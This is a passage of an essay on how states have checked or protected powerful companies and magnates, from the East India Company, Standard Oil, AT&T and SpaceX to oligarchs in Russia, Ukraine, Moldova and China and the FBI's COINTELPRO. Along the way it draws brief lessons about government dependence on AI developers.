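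The Company was a strategic threat in Bengal, where it replaced the government, but officials in London treated it as an asset. They sent regular regiments to reinforce its armies, and in 1767 the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year. It had no army in Britain, but it did have influence in Parliament. Historians estimate that nearly a quarter of MPs in this period owned its stock, so voting to restrain the Company could reduce an MP's own wealth. Men who had made fortunes in India also bought seats in the Commons.

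A crisis preceded each of the main Acts by which Parliament took control:

| Act | What brought it about | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | After a famine in Bengal and a banking crisis in London, the Company could not pay its debts and asked for a loan | Parliament lent £1.4 million, named a governor-general and council for Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about government, war and revenue |
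| India Act, 1784 | Parliamentary inquiries had exposed misrule and expensive wars, and the Company was short of money again | A board of ministers could direct the Company's political and military affairs, while the directors kept its trade and most appointments |
| Government of India Act, 1858 | Much of the Bengal army mutinied in 1857, and rebellion spread across northern India | The Crown took over the Company's territories and armies |

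The Company could still help to defeat a law it disliked. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed to hand its management to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Commons passed his bill, but the Company campaigned against it, and George III let it be known that he would regard any peer who voted for it as his enemy. The Lords rejected it, and William Pitt's milder Act followed eight months later.

Bankruptcy and mutiny did more to make Parliament act on the East India Company than warnings such as Edmund Burke's that it was "a state in the disguise of a merchant". Parliament's first Act to control the Company and its last were 85 years apart. The Company's debts gave ministers an opportunity to intervene in both 1773 and 1784, so a company that never needed a loan might have kept its independence for longer.

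### Standard Oil and IG Farben

In 1929 the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, a forerunner of Exxon, made agreements with IG Farben, a large German chemical combine. Each promised to stay out of the other's main business, and Standard gained control outside Germany of IG's processes for making fuel. A joint company, formed in 1930, later gave Standard a minority share in buna, IG's synthetic rubber.

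War between Germany and Britain made these ties embarrassing. In September 1939 Standard's Frank Howard met IG's representatives at The Hague, where IG agreed to transfer patents and shares to the American side. A trial judge later ruled that the transfers were a sham, meant to keep the American government from seizing German property until the companies could resume their old relationship after the war. An appeals court upheld the ruling in *Standard Oil Co. v. Clark* (1947). According to its opinion, IG's negotiator reported home that Howard had rejected a plan for annual settlements between the companies because outsiders could see through it too easily.

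In early 1942 Japan overran the plantations that had supplied 97 per cent of America's natural rubber, and a Senate committee under Harry Truman investigated why the country had so little synthetic rubber. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, testified in late March that Standard Oil had delayed the development of buna, a synthetic rubber, in America because Hitler did not want it developed there. He also said that in 1938 Standard had sent IG Farben details of its own new rubber, butyl, while Germany was withholding buna. *Standard Oil Axis Ally*, in The New Republic, quotes much of his testimony. In a letter from Standard's files, an employee described showing a Navy official around a butyl plant and was confident that the official "left with no picture of the operation".

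Truman shouted "Treason!", according to TIME's *Dinner-Table Treason*. His committee was more measured in its May report. It found that Standard had "hampered the development of synthetic rubber" but called the company's officials "personally patriotic men", as the Trotskyist writer Preis (1942) noted in *America's Sixty Families and the Nazis*. According to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Rubber Shortage* (1942), the committee also criticised Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending for defence plants.

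By then the antitrust case was over. On 25 March 1942 the government seized the disputed patents and shares. Later that day a court entered a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. It declared the agreements with IG unlawful and required the companies holding the patents to license them to anyone. The defendants paid fines of about $50,000 in total, a trivial sum for a company of Standard's size.

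Standard argued in its defence that it had tried to give the country synthetic rubber before anyone in government asked for it. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, largely supports this. Howard went to the Army and Navy Munitions Board in January 1939, when the government had no plan for synthetic rubber. That autumn Standard proposed a jointly owned company, in which it would hold 51 per cent, to develop the industry. The board offered no money but supplied a letter endorsing the idea, which Standard hoped would give it some protection from antitrust lawyers. Standard dropped the plan in 1940 anyway, apparently because it feared Arnold.

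Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, puts most of the blame for the delay on Jones, who cancelled the government's synthetic rubber programme in February 1941 because he thought it a waste of money. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had started building a plant to make butadiene, the hardest ingredient to supply. But Field also faults Standard for designing the programme around petroleum, its own raw material. Plants that used alcohol instead made 76 per cent of the butadiene produced by June 1944 (321,370 of 425,360 long tons). Standard therefore has a fairly strong defence against the charge that it caused the shortage, but a weak one on the Hague agreement.

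Standard Oil could not have overridden the American government and was never a strategic threat itself, but a hostile state could use its private contracts. Solo points out that IG Farben referred important decisions to Berlin, while Standard bargained as an ordinary business. Germany could therefore offer Standard commercial favours in return for military advantage, and Standard was not watching for such trades. Nobody in Washington had the technical knowledge to judge these deals, so the government failed to notice and assess the danger.

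The armed services meanwhile wanted fewer antitrust cases. In a memorandum of 20 March 1942, the attorney general and the secretaries of war and the navy proposed postponing cases that slowed war production. Roosevelt (1942), in his *Statement Approving the Suspension of Anti-Trust Proceedings During the War*, agreed that "the war effort must come first and everything else must wait". But he required one of the service secretaries to study each case with the attorney general and find that it endangered the war effort before it could be postponed. Cases of fraud against the government would still go ahead.

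The memorandum predates Arnold's testimony, and TIME's *Bone for Business* reported that Roosevelt held the decision back until Arnold had finished. Both facts count against the New Republic's account, which presented the decision as a punishment for Arnold because the War Department won two days after he testified. General Electric was among the companies that benefited. It had an agreement with the German steelmaker Krupp over tungsten carbide, a hard material for cutting tools, and had charged up to $453 a pound for it. The government put off the trial until after the war, and a court convicted the company in 1948. This fulfilled Roosevelt's promise of later prosecution, but it came too late to help wartime factories that had needed cheaper tools.

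### AT&T

AT&T ran most of America's telephone system and made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the two. Judge Harold Greene's 1982 opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* recounts that in February 1952 the president of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the case suspended until the Korean War ended. The attorney general refused to suspend it.

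The next administration was more receptive. In June 1953 the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, told AT&T's chief lawyer that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", according to the lawyer's own memorandum. Lovett's successor, Charles Wilson, then sent Brownell, by hand, a letter that AT&T had drafted. It argued that splitting off Western Electric would break up an organisation on which critical defence projects depended.

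AT&T, the Pentagon's favourite supplier, kept Western Electric in the settlement of 1956. In return, it had to license its patents to all applicants and stay out of businesses other than regulated communications. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting noted that the company could still do other communications work for the federal government, including the Pentagon. A House subcommittee uncovered the lobbying, but its report did not come out until 1959.

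Wilson, the defence secretary, may have believed every word of AT&T's letter, even though signing it made him look captured by the company. AT&T was building missiles and managing Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and would soon win a large contract for SAGE, a computerised air defence system, according to the website History of Computer Communications. A supplier also knows better than anyone what a break-up would disrupt. But Brownell was getting the company's opinion of its own importance under the Pentagon's name.

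In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, to separate its long-distance network from the local telephone companies. In March 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told senators that the network was essential to the country's strategic forces and urged the department to drop the case. Bolling (1983), an army colonel at the National Defense University, explains in *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* that one company designed, ran and repaired the network from end to end, so commanders had a single company to call if war or disaster damaged it. President Reagan also wanted the communications for controlling nuclear forces to be "foolproof", and his administration was planning to spend $18 billion on them.

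This time the Pentagon lost. Attorney General William French Smith recused himself because he had been a director of an AT&T subsidiary, and his deputy also took no part in the case. The decision fell to William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, who refused to drop the case. Greene rejected AT&T's motion to dismiss in September 1981. In January 1982 the company agreed to give up its 22 local operating companies, and the break-up took effect two years later.

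Greene's decree required the separated local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. Bolling still expected higher costs and slower repairs, although the university's president wrote in the foreword that competition might eventually make strategic communications better than before. The Cold War ended without a test of whether the divided network would have survived a nuclear attack.

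### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

On 30 January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sell wireless networks for large organisations' offices and campuses. The department said that HPE and the market leader, Cisco, would together control more than 70 per cent of the American market after the merger.

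The department settled in late June, shortly before the trial was due to begin. HPE agreed to sell a business that served smaller customers and to license some of Juniper's software to competitors. Critics objected that the business being sold was not in the market covered by the lawsuit.

A month later Axios reported that intelligence officials had urged the department to allow the merger because a stronger American supplier could compete with the Chinese company Huawei. The argument is plausible, since Washington has spent years trying to keep Huawei out of its allies' networks. But it came from unnamed officials after the settlement was public, so outsiders could not test whether HPE needed Juniper to compete.

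Roger Alford, a deputy head of the antitrust division until the department fired him that July, gave a different explanation in a speech, saying that the department's leaders had given in to well-connected lobbyists. The department rejected his account. Both explanations could be true, because a national security argument is useful to a lobbyist whether or not it is sound.

Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a federal judge must decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. The Justice Department and AT&T tried to avoid such a review in 1982, using reasoning that Greene called "disingenuous". In the HPE case, Judge Casey Pitts let a group of Democratic state attorneys general join the proceedings in November 2025, which gave the settlement an opponent in court. Gail Slater, who had headed the antitrust division when it settled, left in February 2026. The review had limited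 power to restore competition, because HPE had completed the purchase on 2 July 2025 and rejecting the settlement would not by itself separate the companies.

HPE's case resembles AT&T's in 1981, except that the antitrust division then made the final decision within the Justice Department. If Alford is right, the department's leaders overruled the division in 2025. A competition authority can dependably check a company that security agencies favour only if neither the agencies nor the company can get the authority's superiors to reverse its decisions.

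### SpaceX and Starlink

Elon Musk's company SpaceX sent Starlink terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian units soon relied on them. That September, Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major escalation. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched the service off, then corrected this to say that the area had never had coverage. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a shut-off in parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian offensive that same autumn. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

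Musk had reasonable grounds for caution, since the terminals were a civilian service and the Pentagon had no contract that covered such an attack. Even so, he was making a wartime decision that a government would normally make. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, so the service no longer depended only on his goodwill. SpaceX has also used its control to help Ukraine. In February 2026, at the Ukrainian government's request, it blocked unregistered terminals that Russian troops had been using.

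Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), use Starlink to argue that dependence on a sole supplier is itself a security danger, because the supplier can raise its prices or withhold a service if its owner disagrees with the government. They expect the same problem if the government comes to rely on a few AI companies, and propose that it build and run some AI systems itself. The example became more relevant in February 2026, when SpaceX, which operates Starlink, bought Musk's AI company, xAI.

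The United States depends on SpaceX more for launches than for Starlink. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned 28 of 54 planned national security launches to SpaceX, 19 to United Launch Alliance and 7 to Blue Origin. SpaceX's Dragon was also the only American spacecraft that regularly carried astronauts to the International Space Station.

Two months later Musk quarrelled with President Trump over a budget bill. On 5 June Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon immediately. He withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them without harming the Pentagon and NASA. Trump had noticed the problem and had the authority to respond, but he had no replacement for SpaceX ready.

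Officials looked for alternatives, which suggests that the government depended on the company rather than being captured by it. According to the Washington Post, NASA and the Pentagon urged rival companies to speed up their rockets and spacecraft after the quarrel. Reuters reported that the administration was considering other suppliers, including Amazon's satellite business, for parts of the Golden Dome missile defence system.

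The search has been slow because SpaceX launches rockets so well. ULA's new Vulcan rocket was late, so the Space Force moved GPS satellites from it to SpaceX and became more dependent on the company. Musk and Trump publicly reconciled that autumn, which presumably removed some of the urgency. The Senate Armed Services Committee said in 2023 that it was looking into the Crimea decision, but no court, legislature or competition authority has restrained SpaceX as Greene restrained AT&T.

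### When defence officials protect a supplier

Defence institutions sometimes restrain companies, and civilian ones sometimes protect them. In 1998 the Pentagon supported the Justice Department's lawsuit to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the merger. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, whose AI models it had been using, a supply chain risk. Germany's financial regulator, a civilian body, protected the payments company Wirecard before it collapsed.

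The Lockheed case suggests a narrower rule. Defence officials seem to protect whatever keeps their supplies secure, which means competition until they depend on one company, and that company afterwards. In 1998 the Pentagon still had competing manufacturers, and the merger would have eliminated one of them. In 1953 and 1981 it had no substitute for AT&T and feared losing a service it used every day. A handful of cases cannot prove this rule, especially since a quiet agreement to leave a company alone may never become public.

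The officials were also often right about military need, which is a good answer to their critics. The Munitions Board was right to welcome synthetic rubber in 1939, and the country would have been better off if Jones had listened. Bell Laboratories and Western Electric were doing critical defence work in 1953. Starlink kept Ukrainian troops connected when little else could. A judge or competition lawyer who ignored such needs could do serious damage.

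But a state can restrain a company whose service it needs. Greene broke up AT&T and still gave the government a single point of contact for emergencies. Roosevelt's procedure postponed prosecutions without dropping them, and required officials to justify each postponement. Wilson's letter, by contrast, equated the company's structure with the nation's defence. Defence officials have a reason to equate the two, because a network failure hurts them immediately, while the harms of private power may take years to appear.

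The civilian checks have been very slow. More than nine years passed between the government's second suit against AT&T and the break-up, and AT&T was a stable monopoly whose engineers kept the telephones running throughout. An AI developer whose lead was growing every month could become far more powerful while a case was still in its early stages, and by then the Pentagon might depend on its systems too.

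## Oligarchs and the security services of Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and China

An oligarch can gain power over a state even if it does not need anything his companies sell. Many start with a television channel, because politicians who want good coverage will do favours for its owner. By funding a party, an oligarch can gain votes in parliament, where a majority can help choose judges and prosecutors. A friendly prosecutor can drop a case against him or open one against a competitor, who may then sell his company cheaply. Security officials can supply wiretaps, armed men and secrets about politicians.

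The security services of Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and China have both served oligarchs and destroyed them. How they treated an oligarch depended more on his standing with the ruler than on his power over the state.

### Russia

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin broke up the KGB, and many of its officers found better-paid work with the new banks. Filipp Bobkov, who had run the KGB's campaign against dissidents, joined the banker and television owner Vladimir Gusinsky. In December 1994 Yeltsin's bodyguards, led by Alexander Korzhakov, made Gusinsky's guards lie face down in the snow outside his Moscow office. Gusinsky called the head of counter-intelligence in Moscow, who sent officers to help him. Yeltsin dismissed the counter-intelligence chief the same day.

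By 1995 the Russian government was short of money, and Yeltsin seemed likely to lose the next year's election. Under a scheme called loans for shares, banks lent the government money and held shares in state companies as collateral, which they could sell if it did not repay them by September 1996. The banks ran the auctions that decided who could lend, and they or their associates usually won. In the auction for the mining company Norilsk Nickel, Vladimir Potanin's bank threw out a rival offer of $355 million and won with its own of $170.1 million. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank lent $159 million against 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos and bought another 33 per cent for $150 million.

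The government never repaid the loans. The political scientist Daniel Treisman has argued that critics exaggerate the scheme's economic effects. But its timing gave the bankers a strong reason to pay for Yeltsin's campaign, because a Communist president could have cancelled the deals before they sold the shares, mostly to themselves.

In June 1996 Korzhakov's men detained two Yeltsin campaign workers who were carrying about $500,000 in cash out of the government's headquarters. The next day Yeltsin dismissed Korzhakov and the head of the FSB. Korzhakov was not impartial, since he had wanted to postpone the election, but other officials could see what might happen to anyone who investigated the campaign's money. That October Yeltsin appointed the oligarch Boris Berezovsky, who effectively controlled the main television channel, deputy secretary of the Security Council, which coordinates Russia's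 defence and intelligence policy. Berezovsky held the post for about a year.

Vladimir Putin, a former head of the FSB, became president in 2000 with Berezovsky's support. In June prosecutors jailed Gusinsky, whose channel had criticised Putin. They dropped the charges after he agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the authorities had used his detention as a bargaining tool. Berezovsky quarrelled with Putin too and left the country before the end of 2000.

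Khodorkovsky kept his company until 2003. He funded opposition parties, and Yukos's allies in parliament helped block higher oil taxes. At a televised meeting that February, he complained to Putin about corruption and cited a purchase by the state oil company Rosneft. In October armed FSB officers boarded his jet during a stop in Siberia and arrested him, and a Moscow court later convicted him of fraud and tax evasion. The tax authorities demanded more than $20 billion from the company. In December 2004 the government auctioned Yukos's main production company to an unknown firm for $9.35 billion, and Rosneft bought that firm within days. Igor Sechin, one of Putin's closest aides, chaired Rosneft's board.

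It was reasonable to think that Khodorkovsky had too much influence over parliament, but an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded in 2014 that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. It awarded the former owners about $50 billion. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights had found parts of the tax case unfair but had not found enough proof of a political motive. Potanin, who had proposed the loans-for-shares scheme, stayed on good terms with Putin and kept Norilsk Nickel, which suggests that Putin objected to disloyalty more than to how the oligarchs had made their money.

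### Ukraine

When Russia seized Crimea and backed separatists in the east in 2014, Ukraine's army was too weak to hold the east alone. Ihor Kolomoisky, a billionaire with interests in banking, oil and television, became governor of Dnipropetrovsk. As governor he was no longer strictly a private actor, but he used his own money to pay for volunteer battalions to fight the separatists. A resident quoted in *Poroshenko fires Kolomoisky as governor of Dnipropetrovsk* (Stack, 2015) said he had spared the region the fate of neighbouring Donetsk. The central government took formal command of the battalions, but CTV News reported that he was still thought to have considerable influence over them.

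The state owned just over half of the oil company Ukrnafta, and Kolomoisky's group owned about 43 per cent. Shareholders' meetings were valid only if the owners of 60 per cent of the shares took part, so his group could block any decision by staying away. In March 2015 parliament lowered the requirement to 50 per cent.

The government also dismissed an ally of Kolomoisky who ran the state's oil pipelines, and on 19 March men in combat gear burst into the pipeline company's headquarters. Three days later guards put a metal fence around Ukrnafta's offices. Stack's sources disagreed about whether the armed men came from one of the battalions or from a private security company. President Petro Poroshenko said that no governor could have a "pocket Ukrainian army". On 24 March the head of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, warned Kolomoisky on television not to start anything in Dnipropetrovsk.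 Poroshenko removed him as governor early the next morning.

The state had faced down a man with his own armed followers in less than a week, apparently without bloodshed. But Poroshenko, himself a billionaire, gave the governorship to a former business partner. In June he had parliament dismiss the SBU's head, Valentyn Nalyvaichenko. According to *A trial of strength in Ukrainian politics* (Olszański, 2015), Nalyvaichenko had become too independent and had links to another oligarch, Dmytro Firtash.

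In December 2016 the government nationalised Kolomoisky's PrivatBank after the central bank found a hole of more than $5 billion in its accounts. Kolomoisky backed Volodymyr Zelensky's election in 2019, as The Jerusalem Post noted, and had owned the channel that broadcast Zelensky's comedy show. He faced no criminal charges until September 2023, when the SBU accused him of laundering more than half a billion hryvnias, about $14 million. Five days later the National Anti-Corruption Bureau, which is more independent of the president, accused him of taking about eighteen times as much, 9.2 billion hryvnias, from PrivatBank, according to OSW (2023), a Polish research institute.

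The best evidence that the PrivatBank case is more than a president's revenge is a ruling by London's High Court, where the judge had nothing to gain from Ukrainian politics. The court ruled in July 2025 that Kolomoisky and his partner had misappropriated nearly $2 billion, and it later ordered them to pay more than $3 billion (Ukrinform, *UK court orders Kolomoisky, Bogolyubov to pay PrivatBank over $3B*). They lost their appeal in May 2026, according to the bank's lawyers, Hogan Lovells (2026). In Ukraine, the anti-corruption court refused on 18 November 2026 to close the criminal case (Укрінформ, *ВАКС відмовився закрити справу Коломойського через «правки Лозового»*). Kolomoisky, who is in custody, says officials invented a plot to murder him as an excuse to isolate him (Бережна, 2026, *Коломойського вперше за два тижні доставили до суду*).

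### Moldova

Vladimir Plahotniuc went further than any of these men, because by 2018 he largely controlled the agencies that might have stopped him. He first gathered compromising material on others and later took over the state, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moldova’s Regime Change*. Eurasia Daily Monitor reported that when he fled in June 2019, his appointees ran the government, the prosecutor general's office and the intelligence service, and five of the six constitutional judges were members or nominees of his Democratic Party. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Corruption and the Kremlin’s Malign Influence Operations in Moldova* (2022) describes him bribing police and prosecutors through other officials and ordering ministers to raise their financial incentives.

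RISE Moldova's *The Ministry of Interceptions* found in leaked files that police had tapped the phones of 51 people, mostly Plahotniuc's opponents, between 2016 and early 2018. The official reason was to prevent mass disorder. Police opened one case over Facebook comments about an education union's protest, and in another they hid cameras in an opposition politician's flat. They stored the recordings on 205 discs and judged all but one irrelevant.

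So the police were raising false alarms about Plahotniuc's critics while he kept taking over the state. They had also missed the theft of about $1 billion from three banks, equal to 12 per cent of the country's yearly output. The thefts began in 2012 but came to light only in 2014, according to the parliamentary inquiry described in ZdG's *Politicians and State Dignitaries Involved in Billion-Dollar Bank Fraud, Commission Reports*. Moldpres' *Former Moldovan parliament speaker makes statements after hearing in bank fraud file* reports that Marian Lupu, the former speaker, told reporters after testifying at Plahotniuc's trial that state institutions had been too weak to react in time. Lupu had led the Democratic Party before Plahotniuc, so this explanation may be convenient for him.

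The security services did not bring Plahotniuc down. After the 2019 election, pro-Russian and pro-European parties formed a coalition against him. The constitutional court declared it illegal and the police refused to recognise it, so Moldova had two governments for a week, according to OSW's *End of the dual government in Moldova* (2019). *Moldovan Regime Change Is Rare Example of Russian-Western Teamwork* (Solovyov, 2019) attributes his fall to joint pressure from Russia, the European Union and the United States. Western governments had long tolerated Plahotniuc because they believed only he could keep pro-Russian parties out of power. On 14 June the American ambassador met him alone for fifteen minutes, and he left a few hours later. The court reversed its decision the next day.

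Greek police arrested Plahotniuc at Athens airport in July 2025, and Greece extradited him that September. Reuters' *Moldovan tycoon Plahotniuc sentenced to 19 years in fraud case* (2026) reports that a Chisinau court sentenced him to 19 years in April 2026 over the bank fraud, in which prosecutors say he received $39 million and €3.5 million. He denies wrongdoing and calls the case political. The appeal opened in October. On 16 November the prosecutor asked for 25 years and the defence for a full retrial (Popa, *Apărarea lui Plahotniuc cere rejudecarea de la zero a dosarului „Frauda bancară”*, 2026).

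That month the EU's highest court upheld a ruling that annulled the EU's 2023 sanctions on him. EU officials had relied on Moldovan criminal investigations without checking whether Moldova had respected his right to judicial protection, according to The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026). He remains sanctioned under a later decision, which also accuses him of seeking the Kremlin's help to interfere in the 2025 election. The court's ruling shows that a court outside Moldova was willing to protect the rights of a very unpopular man, though it did not find him innocent.

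### China

Ant Group, which Jack Ma controlled, ran the payment service Alipay and arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans. It kept only about 2 per cent of this lending on its own books, and banks and other investors bore the risk on the rest. In the autumn of 2020 the company was preparing to raise more than $34 billion in the largest share sale in history.

On 24 October, Ma told an audience of senior officials in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality. On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would require online lenders to supply at least 30 per cent of each joint loan, or 300 yuan of a 1,000-yuan loan. The next day the Shanghai exchange halted Ant's share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had made the decision personally. It later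 reported that investigators had found that Ant's hidden investors included politically connected families who might challenge Xi.

The regulators had good reason to worry about who would bear the losses if borrowers stopped paying. But the securities regulator had approved the sale on 21 October, less than two weeks before the halt, and Ant's lending had not changed much in between. Either officials noticed the risk very late or Ma's speech prompted them to act on a risk they already knew about.

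The campaign soon spread to other companies. At the end of 2020 the Communist Party's leaders called for an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital", and in April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba, which Ma had co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan. That July the internet regulator, which answers to a party commission chaired by Xi, opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York. Officers from the Ministry of State Security joined the inspectors in Didi's offices, but the regulators remained in charge.

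By 2022 Chinese technology companies had lost more than $1 trillion in market value, and the government, which wanted growth, began to relent. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan and declared most of Ant's problems solved. By then Ma had given up control of Ant, and the company was buying back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of its value before the halted sale. Xi invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, and a law to promote private companies took effect that May.

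China, unlike the United States, readily treats powerful domestic companies as potential threats. Its 2015 security law covers domestic threats to the state's power to govern, and large private companies contain party committees. But China also has little independent private business to protect, because a company that the party's leaders want to punish cannot realistically resist them in court. A false alarm is corrected only if the leaders change their minds, which took almost three years in Ant's case. No agency could safely investigate whether a businessman close to Xi had become a threat.

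### Who gained, and what a democracy can learn

| Magnate | What the security services did | Who gained | Judgment from outside the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodorkovsky | Arrested him | Rosneft, chaired by Putin's aide | Tribunal found that Russia had expropriated Yukos |
| Kolomoisky | Warned him in 2015 and charged him in 2023 | Poroshenko's ally, then the state as owner of PrivatBank | London judges found fraud |
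| Plahotniuc | Served him until he fled | The coalition that replaced him | EU judges annulled the first sanctions on procedural grounds |
| Ma | Played no visible part in halting the share sale | Regulators and the party leadership | None |

Three of these states acted much faster than the American courts did against AT&T. Poroshenko removed Kolomoisky six days after the armed men appeared, Chinese officials halted Ant's sale ten days after Ma's speech, and the FSB arrested Khodorkovsky eight months after he confronted Putin. In each case the ruler had a personal reason to act, and domestic judges could do little to stop him. Moldova's courts were at least as weak, but Plahotniuc effectively ruled the country, so its police and prosecutors did not act against him.

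These men are famous because they fell out with someone powerful, so their cases probably exaggerate how often rulers attack magnates. Many others made a deal and kept their money. Putin tolerated Wagner, a private army, for years while its owner was useful to him. A state that looks ruthless towards oligarchs may therefore be lenient towards the most dangerous ones if they are loyal.

A law Zelensky signed in 2021 allowed Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, which the president chairs, to declare someone an oligarch if they met at least three of four tests. The tests concerned political activity, influence over the media, ownership of a monopoly, and great wealth. Anyone declared an oligarch could not fund political parties or bid in large privatisations. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise European governments, objected that the law singled out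 individuals and gave too much discretion to a political body. It recommended stronger competition law, media rules and anti-corruption agencies instead. Those measures would be harder for a president to abuse, but much slower.

The Russian and Chinese methods would be hard to copy in a democracy with strong courts. A president who tried to transfer an AI developer's assets to an ally would face lawsuits, and judges could halt the transfer. But a president would still have wide discretion over government contracts, export licences and which investigations to encourage. If a developer supported him, he could leave it alone, and no court could easily make him act against it.

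## What official inquiries found when agencies overreached or held back

Agencies seldom explain publicly why they pursued one person and not another. Parliamentary committees, special commissions and inspectors general can sometimes find out, because they can read internal files and question the officials involved.

Two reviews of COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign against domestic political groups, show how much a review's findings can depend on access to the original files. In 1974 a Justice Department committee studied the programme from FBI-written summaries that did not identify the targets. The committee called the interference with free speech "insubstantial" and saw no need for a criminal investigation. Senate staff then read more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and questioned many of the agents. Their report, the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), describes "a sophisticated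 vigilante operation" against free speech and association. The Justice Department committee also included FBI agents, so the summaries may not be the only reason for its milder verdict.

Investigators working from files are also prone to hindsight bias. They know how events ended, so they can pick out the one message that mattered, but officials at the time had to find it among thousands. Inquiries are therefore more reliable on what officials received and wrote than on what they should have concluded from it.

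### The FBI and CIA against dissenters

COINTELPRO ran from 1956 to 1971 and used methods the FBI had developed against foreign spies. It had five official targets: the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, "white hate" groups such as the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalists, and the New Left, a label nobody at the FBI could define. The FBI counted Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference as a black nationalist "hate group".

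The FBI approved 2,370 actions. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers, which could have got them killed. The FBI's own files attributed at least four assaults to these actions. Agents sent King a recording made in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. In early 1968, headquarters argued that King might one day give up nonviolence and unite the black nationalist movement. An agency that discounts a person's present intentions and considers only what he could do later can end up attacking a peaceful citizen.

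The CIA's part began in 1967, when President Johnson wanted to know whether foreigners were behind the unrest in American cities and universities. According to the Rockefeller Commission's *Special Operations Group*, the CIA set up a unit, later known as Operation CHAOS, that compiled about 13,000 files in six years, including files on 7,200 American citizens. Its index held more than 300,000 names. The CIA repeatedly reported that it had found no significant foreign connection. The White House responded by asking what gaps in the CIA's coverage might explain the lack of one, and the unit grew to 52 people. CIA director Richard Helms knew the work was improper. In February 1969 he sent Henry Kissinger a study with a section on American students, and warned in his covering note that the subject lay outside the agency's charter.

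FBI headquarters alone built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). Between 1960 and 1974, the FBI conducted over 500,000 investigations of "subversive" people and groups on the theory that they might overthrow the government. That count is somewhat inflated because when different field offices followed up leads in the same case, the FBI counted each lead separately. Yet prosecutors had not charged anyone since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government.

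Congress's auditors studied 17,528 FBI investigations of individuals in 1974 and estimated that about 230 of them, or 1.3 per cent, led to a conviction. In about 2 per cent, the FBI learned of some activity in advance, usually a speech, meeting or demonstration. The FBI objected that the study concentrated on individuals rather than groups. Its informants did have successes, revealing plans to ambush police officers and to dynamite two city blocks.

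These programmes show that agencies could watch Americans at home and that officials mostly chose to watch activists and dissenters. The FBI investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years, although a report in the first year had found that the NAACP tended to avoid Communists. Large companies appear in the Church Committee's summary mainly as helpers of the agencies. For example, three telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA millions of private telegrams between 1947 and 1975.

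However, power didn't always protect people from surveillance. Under President Kennedy, the FBI wiretapped a lobbyist and a Washington law firm, and President Eisenhower received reports on a Supreme Court justice's social contacts. The agencies were willing to watch well-connected people when a president might want the information, which is different from asking whether those people endangered the state.

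The scandal produced new limits. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that tied domestic security investigations to evidence of violence and crime, and later attorneys general revised them. The Senate and the House created permanent intelligence committees, and Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. The same inquiries led to the 1978 law on foreign intelligence wiretaps.

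### The gap that the 9/11 Commission found

The 9/11 Commission found that American agencies saw many signs of danger before the attacks of 11 September 2001 but looked for it mainly abroad. That summer the government put its troops in six countries on the highest alert, moved warships out of port in Bahrain, closed its embassy in Yemen, and worked with about twenty countries against al-Qaeda cells. The commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes much less activity at home. On 5 July officials from several domestic agencies were briefed on the threat, but left believing that they could not send warnings to their field offices. Unlike agencies working abroad, the domestic agencies had no "playbook" for such threats, as one White House official put it.

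The 9/11 Commission concluded that the attacks "fell into the void between the foreign and domestic threats". Foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks overseas, while domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of terrorist cells already in the country. Nobody was looking for foreigners coming to attack targets in the United States.

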